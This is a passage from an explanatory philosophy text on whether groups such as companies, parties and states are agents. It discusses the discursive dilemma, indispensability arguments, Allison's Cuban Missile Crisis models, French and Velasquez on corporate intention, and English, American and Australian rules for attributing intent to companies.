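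Under a sequential procedure, the group takes the questions in some order and votes on each one unless its earlier answers have already settled it. In the workplace case, the earlier answers always settle the last question. If that is the question about the loss, the company concludes that its members couldn't bear it, although two of the three think they could. Of the 24 possible orders, the company gives up the pay rise in the six that put the pay rise question last, and keeps it in the other 18. A chairperson who sets the agenda could therefore choose the outcome, and the political party's outcome would depend on which issue happened to come up in March.

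The sequential procedure is also rigid. People who find that their beliefs imply something absurd often give up one of those beliefs, and they are often right to. Townsend reports Pettit's objection that a group using this procedure can't do the same. Pettit therefore prefers a straw vote, which is a provisional vote on every question. If the results conflict, the members consider the possible revisions and vote on which to make.

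Pettit's own example is hard for the straw vote to resolve. Changing any one of the four majority answers would make them consistent, but each employee would presumably favour the change that makes the company's view match their own. Ana would change the answer about the guard, Ben the one about the danger, and Carla the one about the loss. Each of these three changes would get one vote, and comparing them in pairs might produce a Condorcet cycle.

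They would have to keep talking until somebody changed their mind, and not every change would help. If Carla came to share Ana's doubts about the guard, the majorities would be consistent and the company would keep the pay rise. If Ana came to trust the guard instead, she would want to give up the pay rise, but Ben and Carla would still outvote her. The majorities would remain inconsistent, because each reason for giving up the rise would still have majority support. A straw vote therefore takes time and can end in deadlock, but it lets the group reconsider any of its judgments.

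List and Pettit discuss other solutions, which give up different conditions. The company could give up anonymity and let one person decide whenever the votes clash. If that person were Ana, the company's judgments would be her own and therefore as consistent as hers.

Discussion might also bring the members' views close enough together for majority voting to work. It works if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority's judgments are the same as hers and must be consistent. Ana, Ben and Carla can't line up like this. Each is alone in rejecting one of the reasons, so all three would have to stand at the row's two ends.

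Finally, the company could require more than three quarters of its members to accept a judgment before adopting it. Fewer than a quarter would then disagree with each judgment. With four questions, at least one member would agree with everything the company has decided, so its judgments must be consistent. But the three employees would have to be unanimous. They could decide to keep the pay rise but would have no shared view about any of the reasons, and a group like this usually couldn't decide anything.

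### A judgment that no member shares

If the company uses the premise-based procedure, it judges that it should give up the pay rise, although Ana, Ben and Carla all think it shouldn't. Pettit uses this to argue against the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that when we say a group believes something, we mean that all or most of its members do. On Quinton's view, the company believes that it should keep the pay rise. But it is about to withhold the money and order the guard, so anyone who predicted its actions from the employees' views on the pay rise would be wrong.

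This is why realists about group agents think a group can have a view that differs from every member's. Pettit argues that a lasting group with a purpose will face strong pressure to allow such differences. It needs judgments about how to pursue its purpose, and if these conflict, some of its actions will undo others, and its members and outsiders will stop taking it seriously. It could keep reversing earlier decisions to fit the latest vote, but then nobody could rely on it either. So it will often have to settle a new question by what it has already accepted, even when most members would now vote the other way.

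The argument seems right, though its conclusion is limited. A group's judgment on a question can differ from the majority opinion of its members, so the two can't be the same thing. But they don't have to differ in practice, and a group agent might agree with all of its members for as long as it exists.

A sceptic can still reply that the employees' votes on the three reasons, together with the rule they have adopted, fully determine what the company judges. Someone who knew the votes and the rule could predict, without mentioning any judgment by the company, that it would buy the guard. So the example refutes Quinton's simple summary, but we might still be able to explain what the company does by a longer story about Ana, Ben and Carla.

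Like the supermarket board's resolution, the result also has to guide what people do. If all three employees ignored it and kept the pay rise, it would only be a record in the minutes.

Pettit, like Dennett, doesn't demand perfect consistency. He also admits that a group has no perception of its own, that it usually has judgments only about matters close to its purpose, and that it tends to accept or reject claims outright instead of believing them to some degree. A group's response when somebody points out a contradiction is therefore more informative than the number of contradictions. A committee that withdraws one of two clashing decisions does much better than one that carries on with both.

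### Does the group have to be an agent already?

All of these procedures raise Townsend's puzzle again about how a group could adopt one without already being an agent. The painting firm example suggested that the founders could adopt a procedure together as individuals, but Townsend rejects this answer.

Townsend accepts that several people can share a purpose and see that inconsistent judgments would get in its way. But he denies that they can respond by jointly deciding to reason as a group. People who act jointly each play a part as agents, whereas people who reason as a group have to serve as parts of somebody else's mind. He compares people who want to reason as a group to someone who would like to discover by accident that their partner is having an affair. That person can hope for this but can't intend it, because a discovery they tried to bring about wouldn't be an accident. He adds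 that when a group uses a straw vote to check its own judgments, the group itself does the checking, so it must already exist.

The comparison with the affair doesn't seem to work, because consistency, unlike an accident, can be intended. Ben can say, "I'll vote to keep the pay rise, but if the reasons pass, I'll accept the result and give up my share." He would be following a rule he understands, perhaps because he thinks the company will do better if everyone follows it. A referee who awards a penalty under a rule she would like to abolish acts just as intentionally. People often agree in advance to accept decisions they may dislike, and they are still agents when they keep that agreement.

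Townsend also mentions a regress that Cathal O'Madagain pointed out. To use a sequential procedure, a group must first choose the order of the questions. That choice may depend on further questions, so it could need another procedure, and so on. A unanimous agreement can stop the regress. If Ana, Ben and Carla all accept the same rule and the same list of reasons, their joint view is also each person's own view, so it is as consistent as they are. Other groups don't have to choose their first procedure, because a legislature or a parent company gives it to them.

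The straw vote is a harder case, because checking its own judgments is supposed to make a group a reasoner. But the first time the three employees notice a clash, we can describe them as three people sorting out a shared problem. If they keep doing this for ten years, treat old decisions as binding unless they openly revise them, and train new colleagues to do the same, it becomes natural to say that the company is reconsidering its judgments, although an employee still carries out each step. There need not be a first day on which the company was an agent, just as children start to correct their beliefs before they are any good at reasoning.

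Carol Rovane (2014) argues that rational unity always takes effort and will, in individual human beings as well as in groups. If she is right, Townsend's puzzle applies to individuals too, and since people evidently do become rational agents, the puzzle can't show that groups don't. But Rovane also thinks that parts of a human being could have this unity, and that List and Pettit can't consistently be realists about group agents while treating human beings as natural persons.

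Townsend tentatively suggests that a group becomes an agent partly because others recognise it as one. He points out that people may become trustworthy by being trusted, and something similar could happen with groups. A customer who holds the painting firm to last month's quotation gives the painters a good reason to keep records and stick to them. This fits with the idea that the members build the procedures themselves, but recognition can't replace the procedures. Customers might treat the painters as a firm from the first day, but the firm will soon contradict itself if the painters never look back at what they have agreed.

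## Does treating the group as an agent explain more than its members do?

Ana, Ben and Carla's company buys a guard that none of the three wanted to pay for. We can explain the purchase by the company's judgments, or by the three employees' votes and the rule they had adopted. If the second explanation always works at least as well, we could stop talking about what the company believes and lose only convenience. So the third check is whether a group's beliefs and goals explain anything that its members' own beliefs and goals don't.

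### The indispensability argument

List states the realist's argument in two premises:

- **Premise 1.** We can't make sense of how certain organised collectives behave unless we treat them as intentional agents.
- **Premise 2.** If we can't explain how a thing behaves without attributing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.

It follows that we have a provisional justification for believing that these collectives really are intentional agents.

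Premise 2 is a general philosophical claim. List takes it from the naturalistic ontological attitude, the principle that we find out what exists in a domain by looking at what our best scientific theories of it have to assume. The justification is provisional because we might have a special reason to distrust those theories, and scientists may revise them. Someone who thinks theories are only tools for making predictions will reject Premise 2 for electromagnetic fields as well as for firms.

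Premise 1 is the one that evidence can support or undermine. List calls it partly empirical and partly methodological. Whether attributing goals to firms helps economists predict what they do is an empirical question. How much the predictions must improve, and whether simplicity should count when two theories predict equally well, are methodological questions.

List's evidence is that social scientists already explain firms and states with the concepts they use for people. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. That is plausible, since boredom and love don't distract a firm from profit. But the popularity of a model doesn't show that we need it. That has to be shown separately for each kind of group, and it isn't true of the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at this moment.

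List finds the same argument implicit in the work of the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Lars Moen (2019) quotes her view that we miss "real patterns of social behavior" if we appeal only to what individuals believe and intend. Suppose a supermarket chain always matches a rival's price cuts within a week. The pricing manager does it because she fears for her bonus. Her successor does it because he hates the rival, and later a committee does it on a consultant's advice. We can explain each episode in terms of individuals, but these explanations don't tell us what the episodes have in common, and they wouldn't have helped us predict the next one. Saying that the chain wants to keep its market share tells us what they have in common and would have helped us predict the next one.

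A sceptic will look for a common cause among the individuals. Perhaps the shareholders sack any manager who loses market share, so everyone who holds the job has the same incentive. The pattern is real either way, and we need a way to tell which explanation is better.

### Why the discursive dilemma isn't enough

In the discursive dilemma, the company ends up with a judgment that no employee shares. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that this refutes the view that a group's attitudes merely summarise those of its members, but does not by itself prove Premise 1. To show that the group has a mind, Pettit also needs an argument that we can't do without rationality at the level of the group. Roth considers an explanatory version of that argument and a practical one.

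The explanatory version of the argument, which is essentially List's and Tollefsen's, is only as good as the theory it relies on. That theory has to be better than its rivals by enough to outweigh how strange many people find the idea of a group mind. Social scientists have plenty of rival theories that start from individuals, whereas physicists have no serious alternative to their best-established theories. Someone who is already sure that groups have no minds can therefore reject the argument's conclusion and infer that the theory is dispensable. Roth also complains that Pettit doesn't say exactly which theory he means.

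The practical version of the argument starts from the people taking part. A political party that contradicts itself can't pursue its purpose, so somebody has to keep it consistent. If that somebody is the party itself, the argument assumes that the party is an agent, which is what it was meant to prove. If it is the members, each of them has her own reason to keep the party consistent, and those reasons explain why it is.

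Ana gives up her pay rise, against her own judgment about the guard, because she intends to abide by whatever the company decides. The gap between her and the company looked wide only because the table of votes left out this intention. Tollefsen replies that Ana has a reason to accept the decision only because the company has one. Roth answers that this doesn't explain why Ana cares about the company's goals. If she cares because she wants the company to do well, the explanation still depends on an individual's wishes.

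Roth seems right that the dilemma doesn't by itself show that treating the group as an agent is indispensable. But Ana intends to do *what the company has decided*, so we can't predict what she will do on Monday without knowing what it decided. The sceptic can replace "what the company has decided" with "what follows from these votes under this rule". That is easy with three people and four questions, but it would be extremely laborious for a firm with thousands of standing decisions, made by people who have mostly left.

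### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962 the American government found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and it responded with a naval blockade. The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, used the episode to argue that a government's policy is made by a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors rather than by a single rational decision-maker. This directly challenges List's evidence, because one of List's examples of a group-agent explanation treats the Cold War as a game between two players.

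Allison's opening questions show how natural it is to treat a state as one actor. Allison begins with the puzzles that analysts bring to foreign affairs, such as the Soviet missiles in Cuba or the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. He then applies three models to the American decision:

| Model | What it examines | What it leads us to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Rational policy | The threat, and the country's values and capabilities | The response changes when the threat changes |
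| Organisational process | What each organisation is able and accustomed to do | Odd details that fit old routines better than the present aim |
| Bureaucratic politics | Bargaining among officials with different interests | A result that depends on who took part, and that may be nobody's first choice |

If we treat the United States as a single agent, we can explain why it acted at all, and why in 1962. The missiles threatened something it valued, and a blockade put pressure on the Soviet Union with less risk of war than an attack. This model predicts that the blockade would end if the missiles left, and that other officials with the same aims and information would have done much the same. Naval routines can't explain why the blockade happened in 1962 and not in 1961.

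The organisational model better explains which options were available and how people carried out the chosen one. If a navy has trained its captains to radio for orders every hour, they may well keep doing so during a blockade, even if radio silence would serve the government better. An analyst who knew only the country's goals would predict radio silence because it serves those goals.

The bargaining model makes predictions that the other two don't. Half of a president's advisers might want an air strike and half only a diplomatic protest, with a blockade the one proposal both sides can tolerate. If two of the advisers who favour a strike had been ill that week, the government might have settled for a protest, even though the threat and the navy's routines would have been the same.

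The three models partly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit hold that explanations at higher and lower levels can complement each other, and that the right level of detail depends on what we want to know. Someone asking why there was a blockade and someone asking why the ships behaved oddly may each be right to use a different model.

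Organisational routines don't much threaten realism about group agents, because people also have habits that fit their aims badly, and we don't conclude that they have no aims. Explaining an outcome by what the navy is prepared to do still treats an organisation as a unit, so it may only move the agency from the state to the navy. The bargaining model is a more serious rival. If the outcome depended on who was in the room, the country's goals explain less than they seem to. The realist could reply that bargaining is how the state forms its intentions, much as voting is how Ana, Ben and Carla's company forms its judgments. That reply would be convincing if the departments then all acted on the decision rather than each going on with its own plan.

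The missile crisis can't settle the matter, because anyone who knows the outcome can make each model fit it. Allison developed the three models in *Essence of Decision*. Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* and concluded that it neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems. This criticism weakens Allison's conclusions more than his method, which made analysts state explanations they had left implicit, which they had to do before they could compare them.

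### A party that believes what none of its members believe

Moen thinks that in one class of cases, the members' attitudes explain more than treating the group as an agent does. In his example, a political party uses the premise-based procedure to decide whether to support policies that cut greenhouse-gas emissions. All the members believe that emissions cause global warming, but two of them, B and C, are determined to stop the party from supporting the policies, so they vote against the claim about warming even though they believe it.

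| | Do emissions cause warming? | If they do, should the party support cuts? | Should the party support cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Believes yes, votes no | No | No |
| C | Believes yes, votes no | No | No |
| Party | No | No | No |

The party now officially holds that emissions do not cause warming, though none of its members believe this. List and Pettit require an agent to act on its attitudes, to keep them consistent, and to keep its beliefs in line with the facts as far as possible. The premise-based procedure helps with consistency, but here the party fails to keep its beliefs in line with the facts.

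Moen imagines an observer who takes the intentional stance towards the party. She knows that the evidence for warming is overwhelming and that the party has access to it, so she predicts that the party will accept it. Her prediction is wrong, and Moen thinks nothing at the level of the party would have helped her. If she looks at members B and C instead, their votes make sense, because they care more about the policy than the record. He concludes that we should treat such a group as a collection of agents.

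The lie in Moen's table isn't needed, because B and C already outvote A on the second question and the party would have rejected the policy even if everyone had voted honestly. Moen describes lying as a minor sacrifice for extra protection, in case other members change their minds or are lying themselves. We can make the lie matter by adding another reason. Suppose the party supports a policy if and only if emissions cause warming, the policy would cut emissions, and the cost is bearable.

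| | Warming? | Would cut emissions? | Bearable cost? | Support the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Party, if all vote honestly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party, if B and C deny warming | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Now honest voting would commit the party to a policy that two of its three members oppose. If B expects C to vote against the claim about warming, B has a strong reason to do the same, because his honest vote would let the policy through. The same goes for C.

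Moen also discusses an example from Franz Dietrich and List in which nobody lies. One panel of experts decides whether emissions cause warming, and another decides whether the party should support cuts if they do. Both panels say yes, so the party concludes that it should support cuts. But each panel privately disagrees with the other's answer, so every member rejects the conclusion. This case seems to help the realist, because the party has relied on experts for each claim, while each member doubts an answer that the other panel is better placed to give.

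The realist can also point out that individuals, like the party, deny inconvenient facts. Moen imagines Linda, who rejects the evidence for warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does. He replies that we can still explain her denial by her own beliefs and desires, because there are no smaller agents inside her plotting to control what she believes. To explain the party's denial, however, we have to turn to its members.

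An observer who knew that the party was hostile to regulation might well have predicted that it would deny the evidence that the climate is warming, just as Linda's friends could predict her denial. Her correct prediction would come from attributing a goal to the party. She should also check whether the party acts on its official view. If it moves its headquarters away from the coast because of rising seas, the vote was a public position, and the belief the party acts on is that the climate is warming.

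Moen's example does show that a vote can be poor evidence of what a group believes, and that we sometimes need to know what the members want. He accepts that the intentional stance can work for some groups and that individuals also have false beliefs, but he claims that groups have an additional source of error. How much this matters depends on how often members lie and how often the lie changes the result, and Moen has no figures for either. Explaining the result through the members also requires a lot of information. Before the vote, an observer would have needed to know what B and C secretly wanted and what each expected the other to do.

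### Can a procedure reward honesty?

List and Pettit recognise that strategic voting is a problem. They call a procedure "incentive compatible" with truthfulness if members never get a result they prefer by misrepresenting their judgments. Moen explains that this holds when the procedure treats each question independently of the others and extra support for a claim can never turn the group against it.

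Treating the questions independently is hard when they are logically connected. If the members care only about the final decision, the conclusion-based procedure gives them no reason to lie, but it may leave the group with no view about the reasons. If they care only about the reasons, the premise-based procedure also gives them no reason to lie. When they care about a mixture of connected questions, the only procedures that reliably keep members honest are unattractive, such as letting one person dictate the answers or overriding a unanimous vote.

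List and Pettit therefore suggest changing what the members care about. In a group that admires candour, people might state their real judgments to win the others' respect. Moen objects that this makes group agency depend on an ideal, although List and Pettit say their theory should work for real people, who behave strategically when it suits them.

The reply would work when B expects to lose more by lying than he gains. Suppose B values blocking the policy at 100 units and thinks there is one chance in 20 that his lie will make the difference. The lie is then worth 5 units to him on average, so he will vote honestly if he would lose 6 units of reputation by lying. This is roughly the situation in Moen's table, where B lies only as a precaution. In the version with three reasons, B may be certain that his lie will decide the matter. The lie is then worth the full 100 units to him, so mild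 embarrassment won't stop him.

In some groups, procedures can give members enough reason to vote honestly. A judge who has to publish her reasoning under her own name risks looking foolish if she denies something obvious, a risk that a party member voting in a secret ballot doesn't face. But publicity can also encourage dishonest voting. List and Pettit describe a group in which everyone believes a claim, expects everyone else to vote against it and prefers to conform. Everyone votes against it, and no single honest vote would have changed the result. Everyone voting honestly would have been just as stable, so an observer who knew only the members' beliefs and the procedure couldn't tell which way the group would vote.

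### Acting through other people

A group needs people to carry out its decisions. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) describes how one person's or group's act can, under the right conditions, count as the act of another. For example, a company files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and the United States enters into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it. Individuals also use proxies, like the landlord in *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) who sells a property through an estate agent.

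The proxy's authority matters more than the physical act. A spokesperson who reads out a statement makes an announcement for the company, but a visitor who finds the same statement on a desk and reads it aloud doesn't. On this analysis, "the company filed for bankruptcy" can be literally true because people hold roles that others recognise, whether or not the company has any beliefs or goals. Even the shell company that exists only to own a warehouse can file through a lawyer.

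This blocks a quick argument for realism, that companies do things and so must intend them. It doesn't settle the third check, though, because it doesn't explain why the lawyers filed this week and not last year. Perhaps the directors wanted to protect themselves, or perhaps the company's rules required a filing because its forecasts showed that it would soon run out of cash. Ludwig's account of proxies is compatible with both explanations.

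Roth sees a further difficulty about carrying out a group's intentions. An intention is supposed to settle what to do. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday, then wonders on Saturday whether to go though nothing has changed, probably didn't have a firm intention. Suppose the graduate students in a philosophy department agree to tell the head of department about a bad policy, and it falls to Andre to do it. If Andre is free to decide whether to act for the group, the group's intention doesn't seem to have settled what to do.

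One answer is that somebody else will go if Andre doesn't, but then somebody has to make sure of that. Another is that the group can predict that one of its members will go. Roth replies that people who intend something adjust their efforts when those efforts fail, whereas people who only predicted it change their prediction. He proposes instead that Andre can act directly on the group's intention, without first deciding separately whether to do so.

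An outsider can learn about the group from what happens if Andre forgets. If nobody notices, the students had little more than a shared hope. If their minutes list the task and they decide at the next meeting to send Beth, the group has a way of following through that doesn't depend on Andre.

### Are group agents useful fictions?

Moen (2023) argues in *Groups as fictional agents* that group agency can be a useful fiction, but that the real agents are individuals. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez likewise thinks that when we attribute intentions to a company, we are only speaking as if it had them.

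Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three views on which group agents are fictions. The first is that attributing agency to a group is a metaphor. The second is that the agency really belongs to one or more individuals, and we credit the group with it for practical purposes. The third is that our theories of the social world don't need group agents.

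In a passage that Roth quotes from *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit argues that a well-integrated group has "all the functional marks of an intentional subject". It generally acts in ways that fit its goals and its representations of the world, revises those representations when the evidence changes, and stays fairly coherent over time. Pettit sees no reason to dismiss these marks as mere appearances.

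This is a good answer to the claim that group agency is only a metaphor, at least for groups that can make and keep promises. The discursive dilemma is evidence against the second view, because no employee holds the company's judgment about the pay rise, but it isn't evidence against that view in the case of a puppet firm.

The third view is harder to refute in general, because it denies Premise 1. Moen's complaint that group agency depends on idealised members isn't enough to support it. Economists know that no one is perfectly rational, but they don't conclude that people are fictions. The realist can't rely on the marks of agency either, though, if each attribution is made up afterwards to fit what the group did. Pettit says the group's goals and representations should be "independently discernible", which means we need evidence for them apart from the behaviour we want to explain.

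### Comparing two predictions

We can test this for a particular group by predicting its behaviour from its supposed goals and then from its members' incentives, and seeing which prediction comes true. For example, suppose a trade union says it wants a shorter working week, and the employer offers one on condition that it can stop deducting union subscriptions from wages. If the union's goal is a shorter week, it should accept. But if the officers decide, and their salaries depend on the subscriptions, we would expect them to reject the offer or stall. An unconditional offer would be a much weaker test, because we would probably predict acceptance either way.

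Researchers should write down both predictions before the union answers. If it refuses, a realist could say that it also wanted to protect its income, and if it accepts, a sceptic could say that the officers wanted the prestige of a deal. Either may be right, but an explanation added afterwards hasn't been tested. The evidence for the union's goal should come from elsewhere, such as what it gave up to get shorter hours in earlier disputes. The evidence about the officers should be just as specific.

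Allison's organisational model suggests adding a third prediction, based on routine. If the union has rejected the first offer in every dispute for 20 years, we might expect it to reject this one, whatever it or its officers want. A theory about the union's goals doesn't explain much if it predicts the union's behaviour no better than this rule of thumb.

One dispute proves little, so we should compare predictions across several. Suppose that, in 12 disputes under four different sets of officers, the union's goal correctly predicts the outcome ten times, the officers' incentives six times and the routine seven times. That would be good evidence that the goal helps explain what the union does. If the officers' incentives correctly predicted ten outcomes and the goal only six, we should explain the union's actions by its officers' incentives, even if its constitution and speeches were full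 of references to shorter hours.

The predictions may also agree every time, because a well-run union rewards its officers for pursuing its goals. In that case, the best time to watch is when officers with different private interests take over, as with Owen's retirement from the painting firm. If the union keeps bargaining for the same thing, the sceptic might still find an incentive that old and new officers share, such as the fear of losing the next union election. The next question is why members vote against officers who neglect shorter hours. If most members personally want to work less, their wishes may explain everything. But if they would rather have more pay and are enforcing a policy the union adopted years ago, we need to know the policy to predict how they will vote.

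## How to judge what a company intends

Lasting policies are also central to the best-known argument that companies have intentions. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the American philosopher Peter French argued that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of lines of authority and rules for what counts as the company's decision. He thought this structure turns individuals' acts into something the company does for its own reasons.

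### How a vote becomes the company's act

An organisation chart shows the lines of authority, including who holds which post and who answers to whom. Some of the rules concern procedure, as a firm might require two signatures on any purchase over £50,000. Others concern content and require decisions to fit the company's established policy.

French's example is a decision by Gulf Oil to join a uranium cartel, a group of producers who agree to keep prices high. Three executives, X, Y and Z, have to vote on it. Each has many papers from junior managers, including factual reports, contingency plans and legal opinions. The managers may have had private reasons for what they recommended, but their colleagues' contributions have diluted those reasons by the time the papers reach the executives.

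Suppose X votes yes because he hopes for a promotion, Y because she trusts the lawyers, and Z because he wants to go home. Under Gulf's rules, the company decides such matters by a vote of these three, so "X, Y and Z voted yes" and "Gulf decided to join the cartel" describe the same event. If joining also carries out an established policy, such as protecting the income from Gulf's mines, French concludes that Gulf joined for that reason, even if nobody voted for that reason. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) explains that, on this view, the company is itself an agent and not just the sum of its members' agency.

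French took the idea of redescribing an event from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A man who switches on a light when he gets home may also alert a burglar with the same movement of his finger, but he intends only to light the room. So the same event can be intentional under one description and not under another. French goes further by giving two descriptions of the vote that also name different agents.

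The procedural rules explain why the same three people can agree on something without Gulf deciding it. If they settle on the cartel over dinner, they have made a plan, but their colleagues could properly refuse to carry it out until there has been a vote.

The rule about content is harder to apply. Cartels are often illegal, and a company's written policy usually commits it to obeying the law. If only the written policy counts, Gulf never decided to join a cartel, and hardly any company has ever intended to commit a crime. French avoids this by distinguishing a company's basic policy from its public image. That seems right, but it means we have to find out which policies a company's people follow to discover its intentions, rather than just read its handbook.

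### Do a company's acts begin with its members?

Velasquez objected in 1983 that an act originates in whoever forms the intention and carries it out by moving a body they directly control. On this view, Gulf can't originate an act because it has no mind to form an intention and no body to move. X, Y and Z raised their hands and somebody signed the agreement, so the act originated with those people. Velasquez accepts that a company shapes what its members intend, but not that it originates anything.

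In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) criticises a core argument for treating a company as a separate moral agent. He says it rests on a mistake derived from the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. Gulf may have joined the cartel even if no individual in the company did, but this doesn't show that Gulf is an agent in addition to those individuals. Similarly, the players in an orchestra can surround the conductor although no single player can, which doesn't mean there is an extra musician.

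According to Fourie, Velasquez holds in the same paper that people have intrinsic intentions, which literally exist in their conscious minds, while companies have only as-if intentions. On his view, when we say that a company intends something, we are sometimes drawing an analogy with people. At other times, an authority such as a legislature has declared that we must treat the company as if it had intentions.

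French later changed his account in a way that helps answer this objection. He stopped relying on corporate desires and beliefs and adopted Bratman's view that to intend something is to be committed to a plan. Having a plan doesn't require feeling anything. If Gulf has adopted a plan that directs its later spending and rules out incompatible projects, it seems to have what an intention requires. Velasquez could reply that a written plan has no effect until conscious people read it and act on it. French can agree, because he never denied that companies depend on people.

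The requirement of bodily movement is not very persuasive either, because people can act through proxies. When a landlord sells a property through an estate agent, Velasquez would say that the sale begins with the landlord, who formed the plan and gave the order. But at Gulf, a geologist may have supplied the forecast, a lawyer the form of the agreement and an accountant the price, while X, Y and Z only approved the result. Perhaps all six formed the plan jointly, as individuals. If so, the disagreement is about List's indispensability argument, and whether the company's policy explains anything that their joint planning doesn't.

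No pattern of behaviour could refute Velasquez's claim that a company's intentions are only as-if, because he holds that only conscious minds have intrinsic intentions. Conduct can help answer the narrower question of whether a particular plan belongs to identifiable members. If Gulf's interest in the cartel began when X joined the company and ended when he left, we should attribute that interest to X, as with Owen and the school contracts.

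### One goal, or several in turn

French and Velasquez both write as if a company has a fairly settled purpose, but disagree about whose it is. Richard Cyert and James March doubted that companies have a settled purpose. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. The members bargain over targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and usually don't work out how to rank these targets against each other.

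A firm with conflicting goals can still function because each department deals with its own part of the problem and aims for acceptable results instead of the best possible ones. The firm also attends to its goals one at a time. It may rush out special orders this month to please customers, then refuse such orders next month because the factory complained. Spare money and staff let it tolerate the inconsistency.

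Cyert and March tested some of these ideas on a department of a large American store, which had separate targets for sales and mark-up. To price ordinary goods, their model divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $6 would sell for $9.95. The model predicted 188 of 197 sampled prices exactly, even though it didn't take demand or maximum profit into account. The division by 0.6 presumably came from the store's goal of a 40 per cent margin.

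We can tell a firm that attends to goals in turn from one that pursues a single goal by finding a case where they should act differently. Suppose an imaginary shop has targets of £1 million in monthly sales and a 40 per cent gross margin:

| | Sales | Margin | Gross profit | Missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | £900,000 | 42% | £378,000 | Sales |
| April, after a price cut | £1,100,000 | 36% | £396,000 | Margin |

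If nothing else has changed, a shop that wants only profit should keep the lower prices, because they earned it an extra £18,000. Cyert and March would expect the shop to raise prices again because it has now missed its margin target. If it goes back and forth like this for years, it would be misleading to say the shop wants to maximise profit.

The shop might still be an agent, because an agent can have several goals and needn't be perfectly consistent. That depends on whether something keeps the goals from undoing each other for long. If the board notices the swings and decides how much margin to give up for extra sales, and the buyers and sales staff stick to that decision, this supports French's picture of a company acting for its own reasons. If the buyers keep pursuing margin and the sales staff keep offering discounts, it may be better to treat the departments as the agents and the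 firm as the place where they bargain.

### The directing individual

Courts have to judge what companies intend before this dispute is settled, because many laws apply only to those who acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Micheler and Chim (2025), in *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics*, distinguish organisations, which are social entities with structures of their own, from companies, which are legal vehicles. A court gives judgment against the company, but most of the evidence about what the company intended has to come from the organisation.

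The traditional English approach is to find a person whose mind counts as the company's. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager should have noticed. Tesco had a defence if the offence was another person's fault and the company had taken all reasonable care. The House of Lords accepted Tesco's defence, holding that the manager was "another person" because only the board and the senior people who exercise its powers act as the company.

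This test suits a shop with one owner, who probably knows what is on the shelves. It works badly for a chain with hundreds of shops, because its directors can be genuinely unaware of nearly everything that happens in them. Bant argues in *Rethinking Public Responsibility* that tests like this one encourage organisations to disperse knowledge and create barriers to sharing it.

English courts have since relaxed the test by asking whose acts or knowledge were meant to count as the company's under the particular law. Parliament has also widened it. Since December 2023, an organisation in the United Kingdom commits an economic crime such as fraud if one of its senior managers does so while acting within their authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, set out to extend this rule to all offences. But the prosecutor must still prove that a senior manager committed the offence.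 Cheong argues in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that the traditional doctrine is poorly suited to harm that arises from procedures and fragmented organisations, but that English courts have begun to reason about systems in cases about parent companies.

### Adding up what employees know

As a basic rule, American federal courts attribute to a company the intentions of any employee who commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule doesn't help when the relevant knowledge is divided among several employees, as it was in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

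Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that from a bank's Boston branch by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank didn't file the reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the judge fined it $1.24 million. The appeals court upheld the convictions, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into small pieces to operate and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

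The bank's knowledge was not enough to convict it, because the law also required its failure to report to be wilful. The appeals court accepted that the jury could find this intention in an employee's deliberate failure to report, or in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. The court did not derive the intention by adding up innocent states of mind.

Other American judges have been wary of pooling employees' knowledge at all. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a jury couldn't combine pieces of information from different employees to find that the company knew its claims were false if no single employee knew it.

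### Corporate culture

Under Australia's Criminal Code, which covers federal offences, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness an offence requires if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this from what the board or a senior manager did. They can also prove it by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance.

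The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, throughout the company or in the part where the offence took place. So even if a company's handbook forbids bribery, a court can consider whether everyone on a sales team knows they won't get promoted without paying bribes. French needed this distinction between a company's policy and its public image.

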